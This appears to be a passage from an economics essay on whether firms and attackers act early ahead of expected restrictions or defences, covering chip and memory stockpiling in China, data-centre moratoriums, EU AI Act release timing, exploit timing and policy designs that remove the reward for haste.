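The best evidence on whether companies rushed to act before restrictions concerns hardware. Rushed chip purchases and filings are easier to detect than rushed model training because sellers report their revenue and government offices count applications. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. Chinese companies have had good reason to expect each new round and have bought chips ahead of it.

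### Memory bought before the December 2024 ban

An AI chip needs very fast memory beside its processor, or the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. This is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted finished AI chips but still let Chinese companies buy huge volumes of HBM. On 2 December 2024, the US government announced a ban on selling China any HBM newer than HBM2, a type introduced in 2016. Sellers had to comply fully by 31 December.

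Huawei, Baidu and several startups began buying more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in early 2024, before restrictions were announced, because they expected a ban, according to *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Dawn, 2024), a Reuters report from August of that year. Chinese customers provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the ban. Including shipments from other suppliers and by other routes, China obtained about 13 million stacks. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's most advanced AI chip in 2025, uses eight, so China had enough for about 1.6 million chips.

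The figure of 7 million deserves some caution because it comes from analysts who argue for stricter controls, and their article elsewhere describes Samsung's rush as lasting a whole quarter. The rush would be very large either way. Samsung could supply so much because it had struggled to sell its HBM to the makers of Western AI chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has estimated how much of the memory Huawei used. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 chips of an older type, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. These chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but about a fifth of chips fail during assembly, so Huawei would have used 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 working 910Cs in 2026.

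Researchers compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), including chips that its companies rent abroad. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the chips that Huawei made with the stockpile by the end of 2025 amount to about 570,000 H100-equivalents, or a fifth of that total. Only some of those chips are due to the rush, because Huawei would have bought some memory in 2024 anyway.

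Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Fewer than a fifth of them would use the leftover memory, but those chips would provide about a quarter of the combined compute. This would use up the stockpile, which Chinese factories cannot easily replace. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, less than a sixth of what China had bought abroad.

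Chinese companies bought memory early, before the ban took effect. People usually burn oil soon after buying it, but Huawei stored much of the memory and used it over the next two years. The rush therefore added little to Chinese computing power in 2024 but a lot in 2025 and 2026, when the ban should already have been limiting Huawei's output.

Chinese companies have also stockpiled chipmaking machines. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the US government to put it on the Entity List, which names companies that need special permission to buy American goods. As with the American climate bill that collapsed in 2010, people may have hurried because of a restriction that, in CXMT's case, had not come by September 2025. Chinese companies also place rush orders with Japanese suppliers when the United States announces new controls,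 because Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all.

### Orders and deliveries of Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the American limits of October 2023. It is slow at training models, but its fast memory makes it good at running them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for a ban on this chip too, according to a Nikkei Asia report that KrASIA republished. In early 2025 they asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May if possible. One source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion. The Information reported that Chinese companies, including these three, ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year.

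On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export H20s to China. The results that NVIDIA (2025) published for the quarter ending 27 April show how little of the rush it had been able to deliver:

| H20 chips for China | Value |
|---|---|
| Orders in January to March 2025, as reported by The Information | At least $16 billion |
| Rush orders from three companies, as reported by KrASIA | Over $12 billion |
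| Sold in the quarter before the licence rule | $4.6 billion |
| Further sales that Nvidia could not ship that quarter | $2.5 billion |
| Sales that Nvidia expected to lose in the next quarter | About $8 billion |

The last three figures add up to about $15 billion, which fits reports of what companies had ordered. Deliveries covered at most 38% of the orders, or 29% if the higher reported figure is right.

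Even the $4.6 billion was mostly ordinary business. Nvidia earned $17 billion from China in the year to January 2025, or about $4.3 billion a quarter. In the next quarter it had a little over ten weeks to sell H20s before the rule stopped it, so it sold them at a rate of $5.7 billion a quarter. That is a third more than the earlier average, but Nvidia's worldwide data centre revenue grew by 73% over the year. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 made up about 13% of the compute Nvidia sold in spring 2025, and China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Demand in China would have risen without any threat of a ban, because the Chinese company DeepSeek's models became popular early in 2025 and other companies needed chips to run them.

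The reported orders imply a price of about $12,000 per chip. At that price, $4.6 billion would buy about 380,000 H20s, equivalent to 57,000 H100s. This is 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate for China, and the rush can account for only part of that 2%. The conversion to H100s understates how useful H20s are for running models, so their practical contribution was probably larger, but still modest compared with that of the memory.

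The two rushes differed mainly because of supply and timing. Samsung had memory that few other buyers wanted and almost a month to ship it after the announcement. Nvidia had no such interval, and an advanced chip takes months to make. Like truck buyers before the 2007 engine standard, Chinese companies could order far more than the factories could deliver.

Later figures suggest that neither stockpile changed the overall balance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, a smaller share than before, and that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as their main source. These figures leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end of that range is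 five times the computing power of the H20s Nvidia delivered that spring.

### Arizona's 113 applications

Developers can't build a data centre in the last weeks before a deadline, but they can apply for a tax break. Since 2013, Arizona has exempted qualifying data centres from sales taxes on equipment for ten years, or twenty at some redeveloped sites. In mid-June 2026, Governor Katie Hobbs signed a budget that stopped new applications for three years from 1 July. Axios' *Two-week surge in data center tax break applications rivals 13-year total* reports that developers filed 113 applications between 15 and 30 June, compared with 123 in the previous 13 years.

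At the old average of fewer than ten a year, the state would have received about 29 applications during the three-year freeze. The rush was almost four times as large, so developers did more than file those 29 early. The AI boom may explain some of the difference, because it had probably pushed yearly applications well above the old average. But many developers seem to have applied simply because they soon couldn't.

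The state agency that runs the programme told KJZZ, a Phoenix public radio station, that most of the applications came from facilities that were expanding or that it had already approved. Russell Smoldon, a data centre lobbyist, guessed that close to half came from existing facilities. He told Axios that the rest came largely from landowners with no tenants or concrete plans, and he doubted that most of these would lead to a data centre. A spokesman for Hobbs said that nobody would decide to build a data centre just because of the freeze.

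Both men had reason to play down the rush, since a large one would make the industry look greedy and the freeze look weak. Their account is still believable, because a developer that applies and then builds nothing loses only the cost of the paperwork. The developer has to invest at least $50 million within five years, or $25 million in a smaller county, only if it wants the tax break.

The rush could still be expensive for the state. Arizona approved 83 of the first 123 applications. At that rate it would approve about 76 of the new ones, nearly doubling the number of tax breaks it has granted. Hobbs had expected the freeze to save $57 million. Living United for Change in Arizona, a group that campaigned to abolish the tax break, had predicted a rush but still expected the state to save at least that much.

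### Pauses in New York, Loudoun County and elsewhere

Arizona froze a subsidy, while other governments have stopped issuing permits. On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a data center moratorium. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) had listed New York in February among the states where politicians had proposed a moratorium in the past month, so developers had at least five months' warning. By July, 14 states had considered similar bans, and Maine's had failed by a single vote, according to Zafar's *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (2026).

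Loudoun County in Virginia has over 250 data centres, probably more than any other county in the world. On 31 July, WTOP News' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026) reported that officials were considering a pause on new applications. The county's board approved one on 17 November, so developers had three and a half months to file. The pause lasts ten months according to Yurrita's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (2026), but twelve according to Cornfield's *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects* (2026).

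It is unclear whether developers rushed to file before either pause. In Loudoun, they had some reason to doubt that filing early would help, because the county might later withdraw any exemption they gained. The board was also considering whether to end the grandfathering of 23 data centre projects, which would have stopped projects so far exempt from newer rules. Fitzgerald and Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*, report that the board postponed that decision on 1 September. In New York, five months may have been too short for developers who had not already started, because they need land, a grid connection and detailed plans before applying for permits for a large data centre.

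Local governments have been announcing pauses on new data centres in quick succession. *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, published by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, counts at least 42 new local bans between 2 June and 29 July. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres by August 2026. So far these laws have delayed little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports on an October 2026 review by SemiAnalysis, which examined projects individually. It found that about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres were in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late.

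An earlier version of the review found 1.5 of about 20 gigawatts at risk. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) explain in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that most of the other projects either already had legal protection or would not need the affected permit until after the pause had ended. Developers may have hurried to get that protection, or they may have got it in the normal course of business. A data centre due to open in 2027 needs most of its permits well before then, whether or not anyone is planning a ban. Three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the 20 largest states was already under construction by November 2026.

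By contrast, the research initiative Data Center Watch found that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The two counts measure different things, because SemiAnalysis looked only at projects in areas with a moratorium, while opposition can hold up a project through protests, lawsuits or a rejected application even where no moratorium exists.

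The SemiAnalysis figure also leaves out Texas, which stopped issuing environmental permits for data centres on 21 September. Oregon extended its own freeze to air and water permits on 9 October. Barkin and colleagues regard a long Texas freeze as the biggest risk to American data centre construction, because the state accounts for almost 30% of the capacity they expect in 2028 and most of that share is not yet under construction. Statewide freezes may therefore restrict construction much more than hundreds of local ones. They will also leave developers with early-stage projects, and these developers have the most to gain from filing before a freeze begins.

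### Release dates around the EU's cut-off

The European Union's AI Act is a test of whether developers release models sooner to beat a deadline. Its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers have to document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. For the most capable models, they also have to assess and reduce serious risks. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers had known about the 2025 cut-off since the EU published the Act in July 2024.

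If they had hurried to beat it, releases should have peaked in June and July 2025 and then fallen off. The table shows the major text models that four leading developers released on either side of the date:

| Developer | Last major text model before the cut-off | Next major text model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3-pro, 10 June | gpt-oss, 5 August; GPT-5, 7 August |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 22 May | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August |
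| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November |
| xAI | Grok 4, 9 July | Grok 4 Fast, 19 September |

Model releases continued without a gap in August. Three well-known models came out within a week after the cut-off, and their developers could probably have released them a few days earlier if the later compliance date had mattered to them. OpenAI even delayed one model past the cut-off. It had planned to release gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, in mid-July, but on 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests.

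Google released Deep Think the day before the cut-off but probably gained nothing from the timing, because it had announced the model in May and based it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on the market. Chinese developers' releases show no clear pattern either. Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July, and DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August.

Competition is a more likely reason for the cluster of releases in early August than developers waiting for the date to pass. AI companies often time their launches to compete with each other's, and a model released after the date has to comply two years earlier than one released before it.

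With so few releases, this comparison could easily miss one company that moved one model by a few weeks, and outsiders do not know the original schedules. But a strong effect would be surprising, because developers had little to gain from releasing early. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Releasing a model before the cut-off therefore protected it from penalties for one year at most, from August 2026 to August 2027, and by then its developer would normally have replaced it as its leading product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for these duties, which suggests that they did not expect compliance to be very costly.

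Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 generally treat further development by the same company as part of the same model if it builds on the same large initial training run. Claude Opus 4.1 might therefore count as a version of Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. A developer could then keep the later compliance date through a series of updates, which could make meeting the cut-off more valuable. The guidelines also make release dates a less reliable test, because some of the models released in August may have met the cut-off as versions of earlier models.

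### Releases withheld from Europe

European law has had a clearer effect on where companies release their products. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 barred people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025.

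In these cases companies postponed a release or left out a region instead of rushing. Data protection law, which already applied, seems to have mattered more than the AI Act's upcoming rules. Meta's main concern was whether it could train models on what Europeans had posted on its platforms. These decisions did not necessarily affect when the companies trained their models, since they released them elsewhere.

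### Whether anyone trained a model sooner

None of the cases above shows a frontier developer training a model sooner because it expected a rule. Such a case would be hard to document, because companies rarely reveal when they began a training run, let alone when they had planned to begin it. The best evidence would be internal plans, which might become public through a lawsuit or a whistleblower. Until then, the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no developer has done this.

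Hardware stockpiles could have led to more capable models by giving Chinese developers more compute after the controls began. But Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot train their models mainly on Nvidia chips, and that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed its next model. The H20 is also better at running models than training them. Much of the hardware that Chinese companies rushed to buy has therefore probably gone into serving more users, with less effect on how soon they trained their next models.

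## When better defences are expected

Sinn argues that fuel owners sell sooner when they expect either restrictions or a cheap substitute. Attackers who expect better defences could likewise attack sooner, since an attack that works today may fail next year.

### Secret flaws as a wasting stock

Most large programs contain flaws that could let an outsider break in. Spy agencies, armies and criminals know of flaws that the software's makers don't, and can use each one only until a defender repairs it. Like the owner of an oil field who fears expropriation, they may lose the asset if they wait for a better moment to use it.

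Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model this choice. Each year the holder sees how much is at stake, which may be little in peacetime and a lot in a war, and decides whether to use the flaw. "Persistence", *P*, is the chance that an unused flaw still works a year later. "Stealth", *S*, is the chance that it still works a year later if the holder uses it now. With *s* for the present stakes, *V* for the value of holding a working flaw and *w* for the weight the holder gives to next year's gains, using the flaw now is worth *s* + *wSV* and waiting is worth *wPV*. The holder should therefore use it when

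*s* ≥ *w* × (*P* − *S*) × *V*

The right-hand side is what the holder gives up by using the flaw now, because a used flaw is less likely to survive.

In the paper's main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Next year's gains count for 90% of this year's, and using a flaw halves its chance of surviving. The last two columns of the table follow from the same assumptions:

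| Chance that an unused flaw survives the year | Use it when the stakes are at least | Value to the holder | Chance of an attack in the first year | Average number of attacks in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 7.69 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3 | 6.52 | 67% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.52 | 83% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.66 | 100% | 1.1 |

If defenders get faster at finding flaws, so that a flaw's chance of staying undiscovered falls from 90% to 50%, the holder attacks sooner and for smaller gains. Expected gains from attacks in the first year rise from 3.00 to 3.33, but the present value of all gains falls from 6.52 to 4.52. If victims lose what attackers gain, this is a weak paradox but not a strong one. A strong paradox is impossible under that assumption, because a holder facing slower defenders could follow the same hastier plan and gain at least as much. It could occur if hasty attacks harmed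 victims much more than they benefited the attacker.

Defenders can also get better at noticing attacks, which makes a flaw less likely to survive use. After that, holders should save their flaws for higher stakes. But if holders expect the improvement, they have a reason to attack before it happens. Suppose a flaw has an 80% chance of surviving the year if unused and 60% if used, so the holder uses it at stakes of 2 or more. If the chance of surviving use will drop to 10% next year, the model's equations imply that the holder should attack this year whatever the stakes, and from next year wait for stakes of 3 or more. The chance of an attack rises from 83% to 100% this year, then falls to 67% from next year.

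Only holders of a flaw who would otherwise wait can bring an attack forward. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the stakes hardly vary for a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, so such a criminal should use a flaw at once anyway. Any rush should therefore come mainly from states.

The paper applies the model to four historical cases, but this is a weak test because the values of persistence, stealth and stakes were judged after the events. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four secret flaws. If each had a 90% chance of lasting the year and the attackers needed all four, the worm had only a 66% chance of remaining usable, so they had good reason to hurry. The model fits badly with China's decision to cut off exports of rare earths to Japan during a dispute in 2010, because China could probably have kept that threat in reserve for years. Axelrod and Iliev conclude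 that China acted too early. They may be right, but the model is hard to refute if a poor fit can be explained as somebody's mistake.

### Whether faster flaw-finding brought earlier attacks

In 2026, AI made defenders much faster. On 7 April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected companies and open-source projects use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, about twice as many as in all of 2025, and credited AI with most of the rise, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Glasswing accounts for only a small part of the rise, since VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 published flaws to Anthropic.

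It is less clear whether secret flaws now stay secret for less time. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that over three years other people independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two popular browsers, which would put persistence close to 100%. In Anthropic's public ledger of findings, the number marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to about 1,670 (4.4% of the total) in early November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect when it recorded the duplicates.

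Attackers can also keep using a flaw after a defender finds it, until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. The ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November but only 217 repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger covers open-source software and leaves out what companies such as Microsoft quietly repair in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed repairs for 629 open-source findings by the end of November. Even so, a state with a store of secret flaws may have lost few of them so far.

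VulnCheck's best-known figure, that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, is a poor guide to timing. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, explains that the share is the number of newly exploited flaws in a period divided by the number of newly published ones. In the first half of 2026, exploited flaws rose by 10% over the previous six months and published ones by 45%, so the share fell even though attackers exploited more flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate this ratio, partly because more organisations can now assign official numbers to flaws.

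A better test is the share of exploited flaws that attackers had already used by the day of publication, which should rise if holders are hurrying to use them. In VulnCheck's data, that share was 23.6% in 2024 and 29.0% in 2025, then fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure represents about 116 flaws, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025. But Glasswing was less than three months old when the period ended.

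Google's figures, which run to August, point slightly the other way. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that attackers exploited an average of 11 undisclosed flaws a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025. Some of the increase may come from attacks that holders of such flaws brought forward, but it could just as well come from new flaws that attackers found with AI, or from attacks that defenders would once have missed. Google's researchers attribute most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public.

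Attackers seem to move faster after publication. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Publishing a repair is rather like announcing a restriction, because it shows attackers where the flaw is and gives them time to exploit it before users install the repair. Yet about 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days, in line with VulnCheck's figures for 2024 and 2025.

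None of these counts shows a clear rush to use secret flaws. They would probably also miss a rush by states, which have the most reason to wait and try hardest to avoid detection. A third of the exploited flaws in Garrity's count were in software for managing websites, much of it add-ons for the WordPress blogging system. An intelligence agency is unlikely to save such flaws for a war.

### Encrypted messages worth storing

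An eavesdropper can copy an encrypted message today and read it years later, once somebody can break the encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that internet security has long relied on. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST published replacements that should resist such a computer, and organisations are gradually switching to them. Messages sent after the switch should be useless to an eavesdropper, so a spy agency has a reason to collect what it can before then.

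Even without an expected switch, though, the agency would have little to gain by holding back, because copying one message does not use up the next. An expected switch matters when the agency has limited equipment, because it would then concentrate on organisations that are about to switch and leave the others for later. The agency would also have less reason to install new equipment that takes years to pay off, which is the investment effect again.

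How much an eavesdropper can gain by collecting encrypted messages depends on three periods. Suppose a government's messages have to stay secret for ten years, the government needs five years to switch to new encryption, and somebody will break the old encryption in twelve. The eavesdropper gains nothing from messages sent in the first two years, because they no longer matter by the time they become readable. Messages from the next three years still matter. If the break comes in six years instead, the eavesdropper can use everything sent from four years ago until the switch, which is nine years of messages. Switching after one year instead of five would reduce this to five years of messages, but would not protect those already sent.

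In December 2026 the break began to look closer for a reason other than quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had been several years from switching their own systems, but now plan to switch in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

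The announcement makes stored messages worth more to a collector, since somebody may be able to read them soon. But it also leaves less time to collect them if other organisations follow the two companies, as the US government has urged. In the example above, the earlier switch removes four years of messages, which an agency could hardly make up by collecting more for one year. A collector also learns little about which traffic to keep, because the companies are withholding their methods and their statement does not identify the weak algorithms.

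By late 2025, more than half of the web traffic from human users that passed through Cloudflare, a large network company, already used encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Collectors can probably get more from systems that are slower to switch, such as old government networks and industrial equipment. Outsiders can't count copied messages the way they can count truck sales, so they would find it very hard to tell whether the expected switch has made anyone collect more.

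### Whether developers would release sooner or wait

An AI developer also has more reason to delay a release when a defence is nearly ready than when it is distant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company could earn 20 a month from a model that is good at finding flaws. Releasing it before defenders have repaired the worst flaws would cost the company an expected 90 in lawsuits and lost trust. If the repairs will take three months, the company would give up only 60 in earnings by waiting, so it waits, but if they will take six months, it would give up 120, so it releases the model now.

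The result changes if the defence will also take away one of the company's advantages. Suppose the company can earn another 50 by selling flaw-finding while there are still many flaws to find. Waiting three months then costs 110, and the company releases at once. It is unclear whether that advantage will disappear soon. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. Axelrod and Iliev thought that new versions of programs would keep introducing flaws, in which case the company has less need to hurry.

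Other people would bear much of the harm from an early release. If the company bore only 30 of the 90, it would release at once even when the repairs were three months away. But repairing a flaw protects against old and new models alike, so releasing early brings no lasting advantage, unlike under grandfathering, where it can. Attackers keep what they stole before the repair, which gives them, but not developers, a reason to hurry.

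Delaying a model's release until defences improve can also delay those defences, because defenders may need the model to find the flaws. Garrity argues that giving defenders access to more advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. A developer can get some of the benefits of both waiting and releasing by giving the model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. In October 2026, Anthropic widened vetted security teams' access to models with reduced safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

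This only loosely fits the argument for waiting. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that repairs were still the bottleneck when Anthropic widened access, so the company did not wait until the defence was complete. The company may have limited access mainly because the model was dangerous, and might have done the same even if no repairs had been coming.

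The cryptographic weaknesses may be a clearer case. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening their models' safeguards so that the models do not help anyone attack widely used cryptography. Their statement gives no release dates for the unreleased models they were testing. If the companies hold those models back until the new encryption is in wide use, that would suggest an expected defence can delay a release. If they release them earlier, they are probably relying on the safeguards instead.

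## Announcing a restriction without rewarding haste

People rush before a restriction if they have time to act early and can keep what they gain. A government can therefore start the restriction before anyone has time to respond, or write it so that early action brings no lasting advantage. Both approaches have drawbacks, mostly for people who never meant to rush.

### Leaving no time to act

In Britain, a rise in tobacco duty usually takes effect at six o'clock on the evening the government announces it, so wholesalers and smokers have a few hours to stock up instead of weeks. This works for a tax because a seller only has to change a price. A truck maker can't redesign its engines in a day, so a stricter engine standard that took effect the same evening would force it to stop selling trucks.

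Starting a restriction at once also requires secrecy. Hugh Dalton resigned as Britain's finance minister in 1947 after telling a journalist about tax changes shortly before he announced them to Parliament. American officials could restrict Nvidia's H20 chip without notice because export controls are exempt from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and invite comments. Most other rules are not exempt, and a parliament can hardly debate a law in secret. People may guess that a restriction is coming anyway, as Chinese companies did when they stockpiled memory chips for most of a year before the December 2024 ban. A government that consults nobody is also more likely to write a bad rule.

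A temporary freeze avoids some of these problems because the government stops the activity first and debates the permanent rules afterwards. In the early 1980s, a planning agency halted most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, for 32 months while it wrote a plan. In 2002, the US Supreme Court rejected the landowners' claim that such a freeze automatically entitled them to compensation. One of its reasons was that, without freezes, owners would hurry to build before a plan took effect.

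But the freeze itself has to come as a surprise, or people will rush to beat it, as data centre developers did in Arizona. The freeze also delays harmless projects and gives officials less reason to finish the permanent rules quickly.

### Making early action worthless

If a rule also covers existing products, people gain little by getting one before the rule takes effect. In the earlier licensing example, this reduced the value of beating the deadline from 90 to zero. California did something similar with trucks. The 2007 federal engine standard applied only to new engines, but a 2008 state rule gradually required owners to upgrade older trucks or take them off the road. By 2023, nearly all heavy diesel trucks in the state needed an engine from 2010 or later. Owners who had bought early could still use their old engines for many years, so the rule shortened their advantage but did not remove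 it. The rule was expensive for small firms that had bought their trucks legally, and the state paid grants to help replace some of those trucks.

A government can also exempt existing products but set the cut-off date in the past. The European Union's deforestation regulation, adopted in 2023, bars the sale of products such as beef, cocoa, palm oil and soya if they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. The European Commission proposed the law in November 2021, so clearing a forest in response to the proposal would not make products from that land eligible for sale in the EU. The EU postponed the rules in 2024 and again in 2025 but kept the cut-off date, so the delays did not reward new clearing.

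This works only if officials can find out what existed on the cut-off date, which satellite images make possible for forests, and if people believe that the date will not move. Brazil's 2012 Forest Code forgave much of the illegal clearing by landowners before July 2008, which gave others a reason to clear land and hope for another amnesty. The cut-off date is also hard on a farmer who cleared land legally in early 2021.

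### Taxes, quotas and purchases

A tax that starts high and grows slowly gives fuel owners no reason to sell sooner, if it grows no faster than the interest rate. Sweden's carbon tax roughly fits this description. It began in 1991 at 250 kronor a tonne and reached about 1,200 thirty years later, an average rise of about 5% a year. British Columbia began at 10 Canadian dollars in 2008 and tripled the tax in four years. Neither place is large enough to change when the world's fuel owners sell, but a global tax that followed British Columbia's path could make them sell sooner. The main drawback of a high start is political. Sweden soon cut the rate for manufacturers to a quarter of the normal one for fear that they would move abroad.

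A cap on quantity limits what people can do now, whatever they expect later. But dividing the permitted amount according to past use can cause a rush if people can still raise their share by using more. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which protects the ozone layer, froze industrial countries' use of the main CFC gases at the 1986 level. That year was already over, so nobody could raise their allowance by making more.

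In 2016, countries extended the treaty to HFCs, another group of refrigerants. They based the limits for China and most other developing countries partly on each country's average use from 2020 to 2022. Chinese manufacturers expected quotas in proportion to their output in those years, so they expanded their factories and sold HFCs at very low prices, often at a loss.

A third approach is to buy the resource and leave it unused. Bård Harstad argues for this in *Buy Coal!* (2012). If a group of countries extracts less of its own coal to limit warming, but the rest of the world does not share that aim, the world price rises and other countries open mines that were not worth opening before. Harstad proposes that the group buy the deposits that are barely worth extracting from other countries, which should be cheap because their owners expect little profit from them. The deposits that other countries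 keep are so profitable that they would extract them anyway, so a somewhat higher price no longer leads them to extract more.

In the two-period example, suppose governments buy 20 of the 100 units before sales begin. Owners then sell 52 units now instead of 60, and 28 later instead of 40. An announced tax of 20 on later sales raised present sales to 68, while a purchase lowers sales in both periods. Expecting a purchase should also make owners wait, since a deposit they have already emptied is worth nothing to the buyer. But the price rises from 40 to 48 as fuel becomes scarcer, so the governments have to pay 960 for the 20 units, and the owners of the other 80 gain as well. (Extraction is free in this example, so no deposits are cheap to buy.)

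Owners could also explore for new deposits, or threaten to open worthless ones, to be paid for leaving them alone. Getting governments to pay is hard too. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave more than 800 million barrels of oil under the Yasuní national park if other countries contributed $3.6 billion. Ecuador had received about $13 million when it withdrew the offer in 2013.

Buying has no close equivalent for AI. A government could buy up chips, but manufacturers would respond by making more.

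### The case for giving notice

The 2007 engine standard shows why governments often accept some risk of a rush. Engine makers had to develop exhaust filters, and refineries had to start producing cleaner fuel because the sulphur in ordinary diesel would have damaged those filters. Without several years' notice, truck makers would have had nothing legal to sell. American power stations used the notice they were given before the Acid Rain Program to try cleaner coal. Regulators need time too, because if a licensing rule starts before anyone can judge applications, it is in practice a ban.

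Retroactive rules also raise legal objections. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for something that was legal when they did it, and most other democracies have a similar rule. Courts are more lenient outside criminal law. In 1994 the US Supreme Court upheld a tax change backdated by a little over a year, because Congress had acted promptly to correct a mistake.

A government could not fine an AI company for having trained a model legally last year, but it could probably require a licence to keep selling that model next year. The licence requirement would govern future conduct, although companies could still fairly complain that they invested under different rules.

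Parts of a law can also start at different times. A duty to report accidents or a power to stop a dangerous product needs little preparation and can begin almost at once, while testing can wait until there are people to do it.

### State laws and bills in Congress

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three American states that have passed laws on frontier AI. The laws of California, New York and Illinois all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The strongest proposal in Congress would go much further but start later:

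| Rule | Status | Main duties begin | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | About 5 months, or 17 for audits |
| Congress, SAFE AI Act | Draft | 18 months after it becomes law | 18 months |

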